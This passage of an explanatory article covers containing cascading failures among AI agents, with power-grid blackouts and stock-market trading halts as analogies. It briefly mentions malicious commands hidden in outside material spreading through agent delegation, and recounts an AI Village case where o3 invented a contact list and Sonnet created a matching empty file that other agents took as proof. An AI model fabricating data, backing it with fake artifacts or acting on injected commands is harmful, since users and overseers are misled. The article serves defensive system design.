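# Circuit breakers, bulkheads and firebreaks for containing failures among AI agents

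## How failures spread among AI agents, and the devices meant to stop them

In a cascading failure, or cascade, one component's failure causes others to fail. The standard example is a power grid. When a line fails, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then exceed their capacity and fail too. Cascades also occur in computer networks and between banks. Engineers limit them with devices that cut connections, slow traffic or divide a system into compartments, and some now propose the same devices for AI agents.

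An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions, such as calling tools or messaging other agents, towards a goal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the outcome. A multi-agent system contains two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know. They can do this through messages or through a file that one agent writes and another reads.

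Security specialists already count cascading failures among the main dangers of AI agent systems. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists them eighth among ten risks. The list was presented on behalf of OWASP, a group that publishes software security guidance.

### A small team with one model server

A research assistant might be made of six agents. A planner splits a user's question into parts and gives them to four workers. Each worker searches documents and writes up what it finds, and a reviewer checks the combined answer before the user sees it. All six agents depend on one model server, the service that runs the language model and returns its output.

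Real products look much like this. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that starts three to five subagents in parallel, collects their findings and passes the result to a separate agent that adds citations. The lead agent waits for each batch of subagents to finish, so one slow subagent can hold up the whole system. Such teams were still fairly unusual in mid-2026. The organisations Reid and colleagues consulted often had many agents but seldom connected them on purpose, with coding tools as the main exception.

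### Load, content and common cause

Many agents in such a team can fail together by three routes, and the routes call for different remedies.

The simplest way for a failure to spread is through load. Say four workers can each process ten documents a minute and each receive eight. One crashes, and the planner divides its eight documents among the other three. Each now receives about 10.7 a minute, more than it can handle. The workers start to miss deadlines, the planner sends the late work out again, and the repeated requests lengthen the queue at the model server. The failure spreads even though no agent has told another anything false. Agents also use their servers heavily even when nothing has failed. Anthropic found that its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) as ordinary chats, and early versions sometimes started 50 subagents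 for a simple query.

A fault can also spread through the content of messages, when one agent passes on a false claim or a malicious instruction and another acts on it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a hypothetical factory where a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory's schedule, and a logistics agent books trucks. Every agent after the first does its own job properly, and none is overloaded. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes how malicious commands hidden in outside material can pass through several rounds of delegation and do damage far from the agent that first read them.

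Content can spread between agents without a message, because, as *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) points out, agents store results for reuse as well as forwarding them. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system, OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people in mid-2025 and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Agents that later came across the file took it as proof that the list was real, and four of them spent four days searching for the list while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. Reid and colleagues, who recount the case, note that the agents ran on models from different companies, so one shared faulty model cannot explain the episode.

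A reviewer at the end of the chain is a weaker safeguard than it looks. The same report cites a study by Barrak of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, much like a smaller version of the research assistant. A flawed plan in the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

The remaining route is a common cause. Imagine that an update to the model on the shared server makes it read 3/7 as 7 March where the documents mean 3 July. All four workers report the wrong date, and the reviewer, running on the same model, approves it. To the user, this looks like a cascade because the whole team goes wrong at about the same time, but no agent has passed the fault to another. Reid and colleagues (2025) trace such failures to the way the system was specified and distinguish them from errors that agents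 persuade each other to accept. In *Looking Forward*, a chapter on the reliability of AI agents, Xing and Lin (2025) use "cascading" more loosely, both for errors that pass between agents and for faults that reach them from the underlying hardware and software, which obscures a practical difference between the two.

That difference becomes clear when someone cuts links between the agents. If the workers cannot read each other's notes, a misread figure in one worker's notes does not reach the other three directly. Overload spreads through the links that carry work. If the planner's software drops the crashed worker's documents instead of reassigning them, the other three workers stay at eight a minute, but some work goes unfinished. Cutting off the crashed worker without dropping its documents would make matters worse, because the planner would send them to the others. In the case of the wrong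 date, cutting every link would not help, because each worker would still read 3/7 as 7 March. An operator could keep the wrong date from the user by shutting down the whole team, but there is no healthy part of the team to save. The remedy is to repair the shared component or to avoid sharing it in the first place, so the risks of a shared model need to be addressed at the design stage.

The routes can combine. Reid and colleagues list a shared base model among the conditions that make content cascades more likely, since an agent with the same blind spot as its neighbour is less likely to catch the neighbour's mistake. Timing and the pattern of affected agents can help an investigator tell the routes apart, because a cascade takes time to follow the links between agents, while a common-cause failure also strikes unconnected agents.

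### When a fault grows and when it dies out

A short calculation shows why cutting only some of the links can be enough. Leave the six-agent team for a moment and picture a large population of agents. Each failed agent has links to four others and passes the fault along each link with probability 0.4. On average it causes

4 × 0.4 = 1.6

new failures. Each of those causes 1.6 more, so the average number of newly failed agents after n steps is 1.6 multiplied by itself n times. Halve the links to two per agent and the average falls to 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

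| Step | Newly failed agents, four links each | Newly failed agents, two links each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 4.10 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 6.55 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 10.49 | 0.33 |

After five steps, the average number of failed agents, including the first, is about 26 if each agent has four links and fewer than four if each has two. The fault tends to grow when each failed agent causes more than one new failure on average, and it dies out when the average is below one. That average is the number of links per agent multiplied by the probability of transmission, so lowering either can contain the fault. With four links per agent, a check that brings the probability below 0.25 works as well as removing links, and it still lets the agents exchange correct results.

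The calculation assumes that transmissions are independent and that the fault never reaches the same agent twice. The second assumption makes the table overstate late growth, because in any closely connected group the fault soon reaches agents that already have it. A team of six, for example, cannot contain ten newly failed agents. The first assumption can fail when agents share a model, because they may all accept a false claim or all reject it. In the extreme case, a failed agent infects all four neighbours 40% of the time and none 60% of the time. The average is still 1.6, but far more outbreaks end at the first step, and those that continue start out larger. Where some agents have many more links than others, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transmission probabilities replaces the simple product.

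The calculation fits overload less well than it fits false content, because it assumes the 0.4 stays fixed. In an overload, each failure leaves more work for the remaining agents and raises the chance that the next one fails.

### Five devices

A *circuit breaker* cuts a connection or halts activity when a measured signal crosses a threshold, and someone or something can later reset it. The name comes from the electrical switch that opens when the current is too high and that, unlike a fuse, can close again afterwards. In the research assistant, software between the planner and a worker might count failed calls and stop sending work after five failures in a minute. ("Circuit breakers" is also the name of an unrelated technique for training a single model to interrupt its own harmful outputs.)

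A *rate limit* caps the number of requests, messages or actions in a given time, say 20 calls a minute from each worker to the model server. In the glossary of their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues count limits on single agents as a local form of circuit breaker. The two are better kept separate, because a rate limit admits traffic up to the cap whether or not anything is wrong, while a tripped breaker stops the traffic on its connection.

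A *bulkhead*, named after the watertight walls in a ship's hull, is a partition of resources made in advance. Operators could reserve a tenth of the model server's capacity for the reviewer, so that it could still run if four runaway workers used up their own share. A *firebreak* is a gap or barrier placed in advance across the routes a failure would spread along, like the strips of land foresters clear to stop a fire. For agents, it might be a rule that the research team's agents cannot write to files that the accounts department's agents read.

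*Quarantine* means holding back a suspect agent or output until it passes a check, without necessarily deleting it. Xing and Lin propose a similar method called structured checkpointing. A planning agent would use a model's output only after it passed certain tests, such as a limit on the model's uncertainty, and a doubtful output would go to a human or trigger a fallback. They also warn that frequent checks and duplicate models take considerable computing power and energy.

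Bulkheads and rate limits mostly contain failures caused by load, while quarantine mostly contains failures caused by content. A circuit breaker can contain either kind if the signal that trips it reflects the fault.

### Four questions for every device

A circuit breaker needs a signal to trigger it. Overload produces signals that are easy to count, such as timeouts and refused requests. But a worker agent with a wrong figure answers promptly and reports no error, so a breaker that counts failed calls will never trip on it. Bulkheads and firebreaks need no trigger because they are in place before anything goes wrong.

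Devices also differ in what they cut, how they reset, and how much harm a false trip does. A device may cut one link, one agent's access to a tool, or the whole team. A breaker that reconnects too early lets the fault back in, and one that waits for a human may leave healthy agents idle overnight. A false trip is a cut or halt made when nothing was wrong, or at the wrong place. For devices set in advance, the corresponding harm is permanent, since a barrier against false claims also blocks true ones every day.

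In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) built a smart-home service to study some of these questions quantitatively. A planner supplies a device schedule once, at the start. An assistant reads the schedule, answers users and switches a desk lamp. A separate automation agent controls two other devices and never reads the schedule. The researchers corrupted one entry in the schedule and raised an alert either before the assistant had read the schedule or 15 seconds after it began serving users. The table gives the average results per run after the late alert.

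| Control | Faulty lamp commands | Assistant's replies, all affected by the bad entry | Automation agent's commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Reject the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut the planner's future links | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, optimised cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

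Rejecting the schedule had no effect after the late alert, because the bad entry was already in the assistant's memory. After the early alert, the same measure worked best. There were no faulty lamp commands, and all 45 of the assistant's answers were correct, compared with 9 under either version of Airlock. Blocking every device command protected the lamp, but it was a false trip of the second kind, a cut at the wrong place, because it also blocked the automation agent's commands, which had nothing to do with the fault.

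Airlock, the researchers' own system, records which agent has read what, uses that record to trace where a faulty output has spread, and acts only on what the output has reached. Full quarantine pauses the affected work. The optimised cut looks for the least disruptive set of cuts that protects the devices, and in this case it withdrew only the assistant's permission to send device commands. Holds on a task, its results or a queued message can be reversed, but withdrawals of permissions and credentials are permanent.

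In this test, full quarantine after the late alert did no better than stopping the team. The optimised cut kept the assistant replying, but every reply it saved was based on the corrupted schedule, so whether that counts as a gain depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The evidence for Airlock is stronger in the wider trials, where Zhan and colleagues report that it preserved 68 to 96 percentage points more healthy work than the other controls that let no faulty action through.

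Cancelling queued commands would have missed nearly all the preventable harmful actions. Across the service and seven other workflows, only 1 of 76 already existed as a command when the late alert came. Speed matters too, because the first preventable lamp command followed the alert by 7.6 seconds, and a control message to the busiest site could take 2.3 seconds to arrive. Airlock assumes that an alert has correctly named the faulty output, and the experiments measure what happens after that. This leaves the first of the four questions open, and for false content it is probably the hardest.

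## Power grids: relays, load shedding and the blackouts of 2003 and 2025

Power grids have to respond to faults before anyone has time to identify them. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a line and signals a circuit breaker to open when the readings match those of a fault, such as a short circuit through a fallen tree. The whole process can take less than a tenth of a second. Grids therefore offer a long record of the effects of both correct and mistaken automatic triggers.

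### How a relay decides

The most common type on transmission lines, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the official inquiry into the 2003 blackout, is the impedance relay. It divides the voltage V by the current I to get the line's apparent impedance:

Z = V / I

In a short circuit the current jumps and the voltage drops, so Z falls. The current runs through less wire when the fault is closer, which lowers Z further. Z therefore gives a rough distance to the fault.

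Suppose a line has an impedance of 30 ohms from end to end. On an ordinary day the relay measures 200,000 volts and 800 amperes, which gives 250 ohms. A short circuit halfway along the line brings the reading down to about 15 ohms. (Real relays also take account of the timing between voltage and current, which this example ignores.)

Each end of the line has a relay with three settings, or zones.

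| Zone | How far it reaches | Delay before it trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% of the line | None |
| 2 | The whole line and slightly beyond | Slight |
| 3 | Well beyond the line | 1 to 2 seconds |

The delays let the breaker nearest the fault act first, which engineers call selectivity. If a tree falls on the next line, that line's own relays trip in zone 1. The fault also lies within zone 3 of the first line's relay, but it is cleared before the delay runs out, so the first line stays in service. The backup breaker opens only if the nearer one jams, which disconnects more of the grid than necessary but still clears the fault.

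Resetting is often automatic too. Most faults on North American lines are temporary, so many breakers close again within about half a second. This is risky because the grids at the two ends may have drifted out of step in the meantime. During the 2003 blackout, one Michigan line reclosed with its two sides 70 degrees apart in the alternating-current cycle. The investigators found no evidence that this harmed nearby generators, but they suggested studying a relay that would check whether the two sides were in step before reclosing.

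When a breaker opens, the line's load shifts immediately to the remaining lines, and more of it takes the paths with lower impedance. If three equal lines carry a total of 300 megawatts (MW) and one trips, the load on each of the other two rises from 100 MW to 150 MW. If each line's limit is 130 MW, both are now overloaded.

### Shedding load and splitting the grid

A grid stores almost no energy, so generation has to match demand from moment to moment. The frequency of the alternating current, normally 60 cycles per second (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe, falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand.

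If the frequency falls too far, automatic load shedding disconnects some customers so the grid can keep serving the rest, much as an overloaded web server may refuse some requests. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a technical note from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), describes the usual design. Relays disconnect blocks of customers in stages, each at a lower frequency than the last, and some smaller grids also react to how fast the frequency is dropping. With 9,000 MW of generation and 10,000 MW of demand, the stages must together remove about 1,000 MW of demand.

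EPRI describes a five-year international trend of load-shedding schemes disconnecting less load than expected in major events. One explanation is the spread of small local generators, since cutting off a district with many rooftop solar panels removes supply along with demand.

Operators and relays can also split a grid into islands, each running on its own generation. An island survives if its generation and demand roughly match when the split happens, or if load shedding can quickly close the gap. Splitting cuts off support from neighbouring grids, and EPRI notes that the industry has moved away from cutting the lines between grids unless it has to.

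### August 2003: sound lines that looked faulty

The blackout of 14 August 2003 hit an area of the United States and Ontario with an estimated 50 million people. It began in northern Ohio, where power lines carrying less than their rated load sagged into trees that the utility had not trimmed. From 15:05, one line after another failed, and the remaining lines had to carry more power.

At 16:05:57 the Sammis-Star line, a main route into northern Ohio, tripped on zone 3 although it had no fault. The relay worked as designed. The line was carrying more than its emergency rating at a low voltage, and a low voltage divided by a high current gives the same small Z as a distant short circuit. On the invented line above, 180,000 volts and 2,100 amperes would give about 86 ohms, so a zone 3 relay set to reach 90 ohms would trip.

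Another thirteen important lines tripped in the same way over the next five minutes. Some were tripped by zone 2 relays in Michigan that engineers had set to reach as far as zone 3 relays, but without the zone 3 delay. Each trip pushed power onto lines that were already heavily loaded.

For a while the grid stabilized after each loss. Then, from 16:10:36, lines across Michigan opened within about two seconds of each other, and the power that had been crossing the state began flowing the other way around Lake Erie. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from roughly 300 MW to 3,700 MW. By 16:13, seven minutes after Sammis-Star, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

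The Task Force thought that without the zone 3 trips, the grid would probably have stayed stable while overloaded lines heated up and sagged until they touched something. That might have given operators between 15 minutes and an hour to disconnect some customers in Ohio. One Ohio line had lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180% of its normal rating. The investigators concluded that the relays did not cause the blackout but "greatly expanded and accelerated" it. This conclusion rests partly on simulation, and they accepted that it might never be possible to fully prove any account of such fast events. The recorded trips are stronger evidence, because they show one relay after another opening lines that had no fault.

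The report calls these relays the "common mode of failure". Overload spread the failure from line to line, but a shared relay setting made each line react in the same wrong way. Many North American regions had by then stopped using zone 3 on their larger lines for this reason.

Northeast Ohio had no automatic scheme for shedding load at low voltage. The investigators' modelling suggests that one might have acted by 16:09:06 and removed enough demand to reduce or eliminate the later overloads. A separate scheme that responded to low frequency began shedding load in the Cleveland area at 16:10:39. It disconnected about 1,750 MW in 11 seconds, but the remaining generation still could not meet the remaining demand.

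The cascade stopped partly because swings in voltage and current weakened with distance, and because dense networks of high-voltage lines to the south and west absorbed them without tripping. The cascade spread instead through the areas with the fewest lines, where each line had to carry a larger share of the surge. Once every alternating-current line between the northeast and the rest of the eastern grid had tripped, the disturbance could not spread further.

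Areas outside the split were mostly unaffected. Inside it, the northeast had been importing power, and without those imports it generated too little and broke up into smaller islands. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime provinces kept power because generation there roughly matched demand. Western New York kept about half of its load. Much of the rest lost power, and according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003), some parts of the United States had no power for two days, while parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

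### April 2025: a collapse from high voltage

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 unfolded differently because the protective devices were responding to excessive voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a 49-member panel to investigate, and the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls the event the first of its kind. It may not remain an isolated case, since Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that another ENTSO-E panel had traced a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage.

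Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that does no lasting work but flows back and forth as electric and magnetic fields build up and fade. Voltage rises near equipment that supplies reactive power and falls near equipment that absorbs it. A long, lightly loaded line supplies reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry less power.

Around noon, power and voltage on the Spanish grid began to oscillate. Operators damped the oscillations by cutting exports to France and connecting more lines. Both steps also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts (kV) on its main 400 kV network, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, and this higher limit left little margin before generators' protection would disconnect them. Operators could also absorb reactive power with large coils called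 shunt reactors, but they had to switch these by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

The table combines ENTSO-E's figures for the lost generation with more precise timings that Modern Power Systems took from the panel's factual report of October 2025. The time of the full blackout comes from Digital Substation, a trade publication.

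| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins |
| 12:33:20.5 | The link to Morocco opens |
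| 12:33:21.5 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24.0 | The direct-current link to France trips |
| 12:33:29 | Full blackout |

The first three losses totaled about 2,010 MW, or 8% of the 25,638 MW of demand that Spain went on to lose. Portugal lost another 5,900 MW. No generator in Portugal had disconnected before 12:33:18. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring, coordination* reports that the panel's co-leader, Klaus Kaschnitz, described that moment as the "point of no return".

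Disconnecting at high voltage protects a generator's own equipment. But many of the Spanish generators had been absorbing reactive power, which helped hold the voltage down. When they disconnected, the voltage rose further and more generators reached their limits. Most renewable plants ran with a fixed ratio between ordinary and reactive power, so they did not absorb more as the voltage rose.

Some of the generators disconnected earlier than they should have. In Granada, the protection acted on the voltage at the lower-voltage side of a transformer while the main grid was at 417.9 kV, well within the Spanish limit. According to Digital Substation's summary of the final report, at least ten trips broke the applicable requirements, and some units tripped instantly on a voltage measured away from their connection to the grid. The cause of many other trips remains unknown. WattClarity's *Final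 Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that the plant owners had no fault recordings to hand over. There is good evidence that high voltage caused generators to disconnect and that this raised the voltage further, but nobody can say how many would have stayed connected with correct settings.

As generation dropped, frequency fell and the load-shedding schemes in both countries activated. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, found that shedding had worked correctly on the transmission grid, but it lacked the data to judge the local distribution networks. According to ENTSO-E, shedding failed because it could not stop a collapse driven by overvoltage. It responded to the shortage of generation, but the high voltage causing that shortage continued.

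Load shedding may even have worsened the overvoltage, because disconnecting customers leaves the lines that serve them lightly loaded, which pushes the voltage up. *Iberia blackout caused by 'overvoltage' and 'chain reaction' says Spain* (Latief, 2025) describes a Spanish government report which states that shedding may have contributed to the rise in this way. EPRI warns that, in grids generally, shedding tends to worsen overvoltage and speed up the collapse. Its note received funding from Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies with a stake in how people explain the blackout, but the mechanism is ordinary physics and the government identified it separately. ENTSO-E's diagram of causes includes a further loss of reactive-power absorption by both generators and customers' equipment, but doesn't attribute that loss to shedding.

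The direction of the effect is fairly clear, but its size is not. Load shedding began at 12:33:19, a second after the point that Kaschnitz identified, so it cannot have started the runaway and at most hastened a collapse already under way.

### What the split from France did

The lines to France opened because their protection detected that the two grids had fallen out of step. The split did not save Spain or Portugal, where the shortage of power kept growing. The direct-current link, which had been carrying power from Spain to France, did not trip until 2.4 seconds after the split.

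France lost about 7 MW of demand and one nuclear plant, which tripped. ENTSO-E reports no disturbance in the rest of Europe. Separation very probably helped, because grids that stay connected while out of step exchange large surges of power that can trip more lines. EPRI credits this kind of protection with generally keeping disturbances out of the healthy parts of the European grid. But we can't know what would have happened on 28 April if the lines had stayed connected, and distance may also have helped, as in 2003.

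Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, told Reuters that doubling the capacity of the links to France would not have prevented the 2025 blackout, according to The Sun (Malaysia). The Spanish and Portuguese governments have asked the European Union to help build more or stronger links.

### How many links are best?

*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) stud ​ies cascades in networks in general, using what physicists call a sandpile model. Grains, which stand for load, fall on random nodes. When a node with k neighbours has collected k grains, it topples and sends one to each neighbour, which may topple in turn. A small share of the grains, 1% in the main simulations, vanishes in transit so that the network does not fill up.

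The main experiment used two networks of 2,000 nodes each. Every node had three neighbours in its own network and, with probability p, a link to the other network. The researchers dropped two million grains and counted how often a cascade toppled more than half of one network.

Such cascades were rarest when p was about 0.075, or around 150 links between the two networks. They were 70% less common there than at p = 0.001, where the networks were almost separate, and became more common again above 0.075.

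The calculation from the previous section helps explain the fall. A grain that lands on a node with k neighbours topples it with probability 1/k, and a toppling node sends out k grains. On average, then, each toppling causes

k × 1/k = 1

further toppling, exactly on the border between growth and decline. Most cascades at that border are small, and a few are enormous. Links to a second network divert some of the load. With three neighbours per node, the average number of new topplings becomes 1 − p/4 in the same network and p/4 in the other. At p = 0.075 these are 0.981 and 0.019. The difference from 1 looks trivial, but over 50 steps it reduces the average number of new topplings in the first network to 0.39, leaving aside any load that comes back.

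With too many links between the networks, more of the load comes back, and cascades that begin in the other network cross over more easily. Extra links also raise the capacity of the nodes they join, so the system holds more load on average and a large cascade has more load to spread.

The number of links between the networks that is best for one of them is not the best for both together. Across the whole system, the largest cascades grew steadily as p increased. To find out why, the researchers replaced some links inside each network with links between the two, which left the total capacity unchanged. The largest cascades then barely grew, so the added capacity had caused most of the earlier growth. Small cascades were rarest when there were no links between the networks. The best p also differed between two unequal networks. When the nodes of one had three internal neighbours and those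 of the other had four, the first did best at a p of about 0.05 and the second at about 0.3.

Brummitt and colleagues also ran the model on maps of two real power grids in the southeastern United States, which had 439 and 504 nodes and only eight links between them. Increasing the number of links from zero to eight, and then to sixteen, made the largest cascades in one of the grids smaller. But the model leaves out the laws that govern how current divides among lines, and a toppled node returns to service immediately, whereas a tripped line usually stays out. The model supports the idea that some connection can be safer than none, but a grid operator can't use it to decide how many lines to build, and nothing in it corresponds to the voltage problem of 2025.

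### What carries over to agents

In both blackouts, devices that protected single pieces of equipment made matters worse for the whole grid. Rules that protect single agents could do the same to a team. Suppose each worker in the research assistant follows the sensible rule of not accepting documents when its queue gets too long. The first worker to stop overloads the others, just as a crashed worker would, until the whole team has stopped.

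Selectivity could be a partial remedy. If a worker's search tool hangs, the worker could give up on the tool after 10 seconds, while the planner waits 30 seconds before giving up on the worker, so that the smallest cut comes first. If the delays were reversed, the planner would discard a healthy worker because of a broken tool.

The load shedding of 2025 shows the risk of devices that respond to the wrong kind of failure. An overloaded model server might turn away low-priority requests, and an operator might well have classed the reviewer's checks as low priority. Turning them away would relieve the overload, but if the workers were also passing on a false claim, it would stop the only agent placed to catch it.

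Grids and agent systems differ in how they reroute load. When a power line opens, physical laws determine where its power goes, and engineers can calculate the result in advance. A planner whose worker has crashed can send the documents to another worker, hold them for an hour, use a different model server or drop them. These options give agents more ways to relieve an overload, because their work, unlike electricity, can usually wait, but they also make the effect of cutting a connection harder to predict. An agent that can no longer message another agent may leave the same material in a shared file, as happened by accident with the empty contact list in AI Village, so a barrier between agents has to cover files and stored memory as well as messages.

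False claims also differ from load in that an agent still has a claim after passing it on. In Brummitt and colleagues' sandpile model, a second network helps because it takes load away from the first. A link to a second team of agents could therefore provide spare capacity in an overload, but it would help against a false claim only if the second team checked what it received.

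## Stock exchanges: trading halts, and proposals to halt AI agents the same way

Stock exchanges halt trading mainly to give people time, whereas relays on a power grid protect equipment from damage. The danger is that people and programs sell because prices are falling, which makes prices fall further. A pause gives potential buyers time to learn what is happening and decide whether shares have become cheap.

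### From the crash of 1987 to the rules in force in 2026

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. Some of the selling came from portfolio insurance, a strategy in which fund managers used computer models to decide when to sell futures (contracts to trade at an agreed price on a later date) as prices fell. Their selling lowered prices further, which led to more selling under the same strategy. Orders also overloaded the exchanges' systems, which left many investors unsure whether their trades had gone through.

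A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady recommended coordinated trading halts in January 1988. It argued that a halt would give firms time to check that their trading partners could still pay, and let exchanges publish the imbalance between buyers and sellers, which might attract buyers. It also said a halt would make clear to everyone that a market can absorb only so much selling at once, which users of portfolio insurance had overlooked.

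Under the first rules, adopted that October, trading stopped for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points, which was then about 12%. By 27 October 1997 the exchanges had raised the threshold to 350 points, but share prices had risen so far that 350 points was only 4.5%. Trading stopped for half an hour that afternoon, and within half an hour of restarting, the Dow hit the next threshold, which closed the market for the day. The exchanges switched to percentage thresholds the following year.

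The current thresholds date from 2012, when all US stock exchanges adopted uniform rules as a pilot, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2020). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, made them permanent in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022). The market-wide rules are based on the fall in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from the previous day's close. Separate price bands cover single stocks. The table draws on NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) and an SEC order, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026).

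| Device | Trigger | What it stops | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, level 1 | Index falls 7% between 09:30 and 15:25 | All US stock and options trading | Auctions after at least 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 2 | Index falls 13% in the same hours | All US stock and options trading | Auctions after at least 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 3 | Index falls 20% at any time | All US stock and options trading | Next trading day |
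| Daytime price band | Best quote stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds | One stock | After five minutes |
| Overnight price band | An order would trade outside the band | That trade only | No automatic pause |

Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day, so after a 7% fall triggers level 1, trading does not halt again unless the index is down 13%.

The daytime band for most large companies' shares extends 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes, so a stock averaging $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75, traders have 15 seconds to accept or withdraw it before a pause begins. Stocks reached the edge of a band like this 97,195 times in 2025, but because of the 15-second wait, only 10,763 of those cases (11%) led to a pause. The LULD Plan Operating Committee concluded that the bands needed no adjustment.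 However, its members are mostly the exchanges that run the bands, and counts of pauses cannot show what would have happened without them.

The new overnight bands apply from 21:00 to 04:00 and are set 20% beyond two reference prices, the official close and the last sale at 19:45. The National's *US stock exchanges move to 23-hour trading, five days a week* (2026) reported the change in hours on 6 December, the day the bands were expected to take effect under the SEC order. An exchange may still choose to halt a stock at night, but the stock then stays closed until the overnight session ends, when more buyers are likely to be trading.

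Exchanges have to design the restart as carefully as the halt. After a market-wide halt, NYSE collects orders and holds an auction to set a single opening price for each stock. On two of its electronic exchanges, if the auction cannot produce a price within preset limits, software widens the limits and tries again five minutes later. Some member firms must also rehearse the halt every year, and NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) reminded them of a test on 11 April.

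### Four episodes

The shortest well-known halt lasted five seconds, on 6 May 2010. That day a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders were rapidly passing contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The futures fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

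At 14:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the futures because the orders already waiting would have set off a further cascade of price falls. Trading resumed at 14:45:33, and the price soon began to recover. The regulators' joint staff report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause. Researchers still disagree about how much the big sell order contributed to the fall, but the recovery began so soon after the pause that coincidence seems unlikely.

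The pause covered only the futures. Individual stocks kept falling, and over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The market-wide halt did not trigger, because its threshold was then 10% and the Dow fell just over 9%. Exchanges introduced single-stock pauses that summer and later replaced them with the current price bands.

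The price bands worked poorly on the morning of 24 August 2015. After heavy falls in Asia, US shares opened sharply lower, and trading paused 1,278 times in 471 securities, according to an SEC staff research note published that December. Most of these securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. When some of the shares in the basket stop trading, nobody knows exactly what the basket is worth, and traders who buy the fund cannot protect themselves by selling the shares in it, so many held back from trading. One fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell as much as 26%, while the index was down about 5%.

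Each pause followed its rule, and the index never fell close to the market-wide threshold. Like the zone 3 relays of 2003, the pauses responded to one component at a time and made it harder for the whole system to stabilize. A halt in one stock also removed information that traders in other securities needed.

China's market-wide breaker took effect on 1 January 2016 and lasted four trading days. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The breaker tripped twice before the regulator suspended it on the evening of 7 January. In the United States, by contrast, falling prices triggered the level 1 halt four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, but never triggered level 2.

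| Date | First halt began | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| China, 4 January 2016 | About 13:12 | Reached 7% about seven minutes after reopening |
| China, 7 January 2016 | About 09:42 | Reached 7% about two minutes after reopening |
| US, 9 March 2020 | 09:34 | Closed down 7.6% |
| US, 12 March 2020 | 09:35 | Closed down 9.5% |
| US, 16 March 2020 | 09:30 | Closed down 12.0% |
| US, 18 March 2020 | 12:56 | Closed down 5.2% |

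The gap between thresholds is one likely reason for the difference. After the first Chinese halt, a fall of two more percentage points would prevent investors from selling until the next day. In the United States, the second halt required a fall of six more points and would also last only 15 minutes. The two markets differed in other ways, including China's large number of small investors, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rule. But the Chinese regulator blamed a "magnet effect" for part of the trouble.

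### The magnet effect

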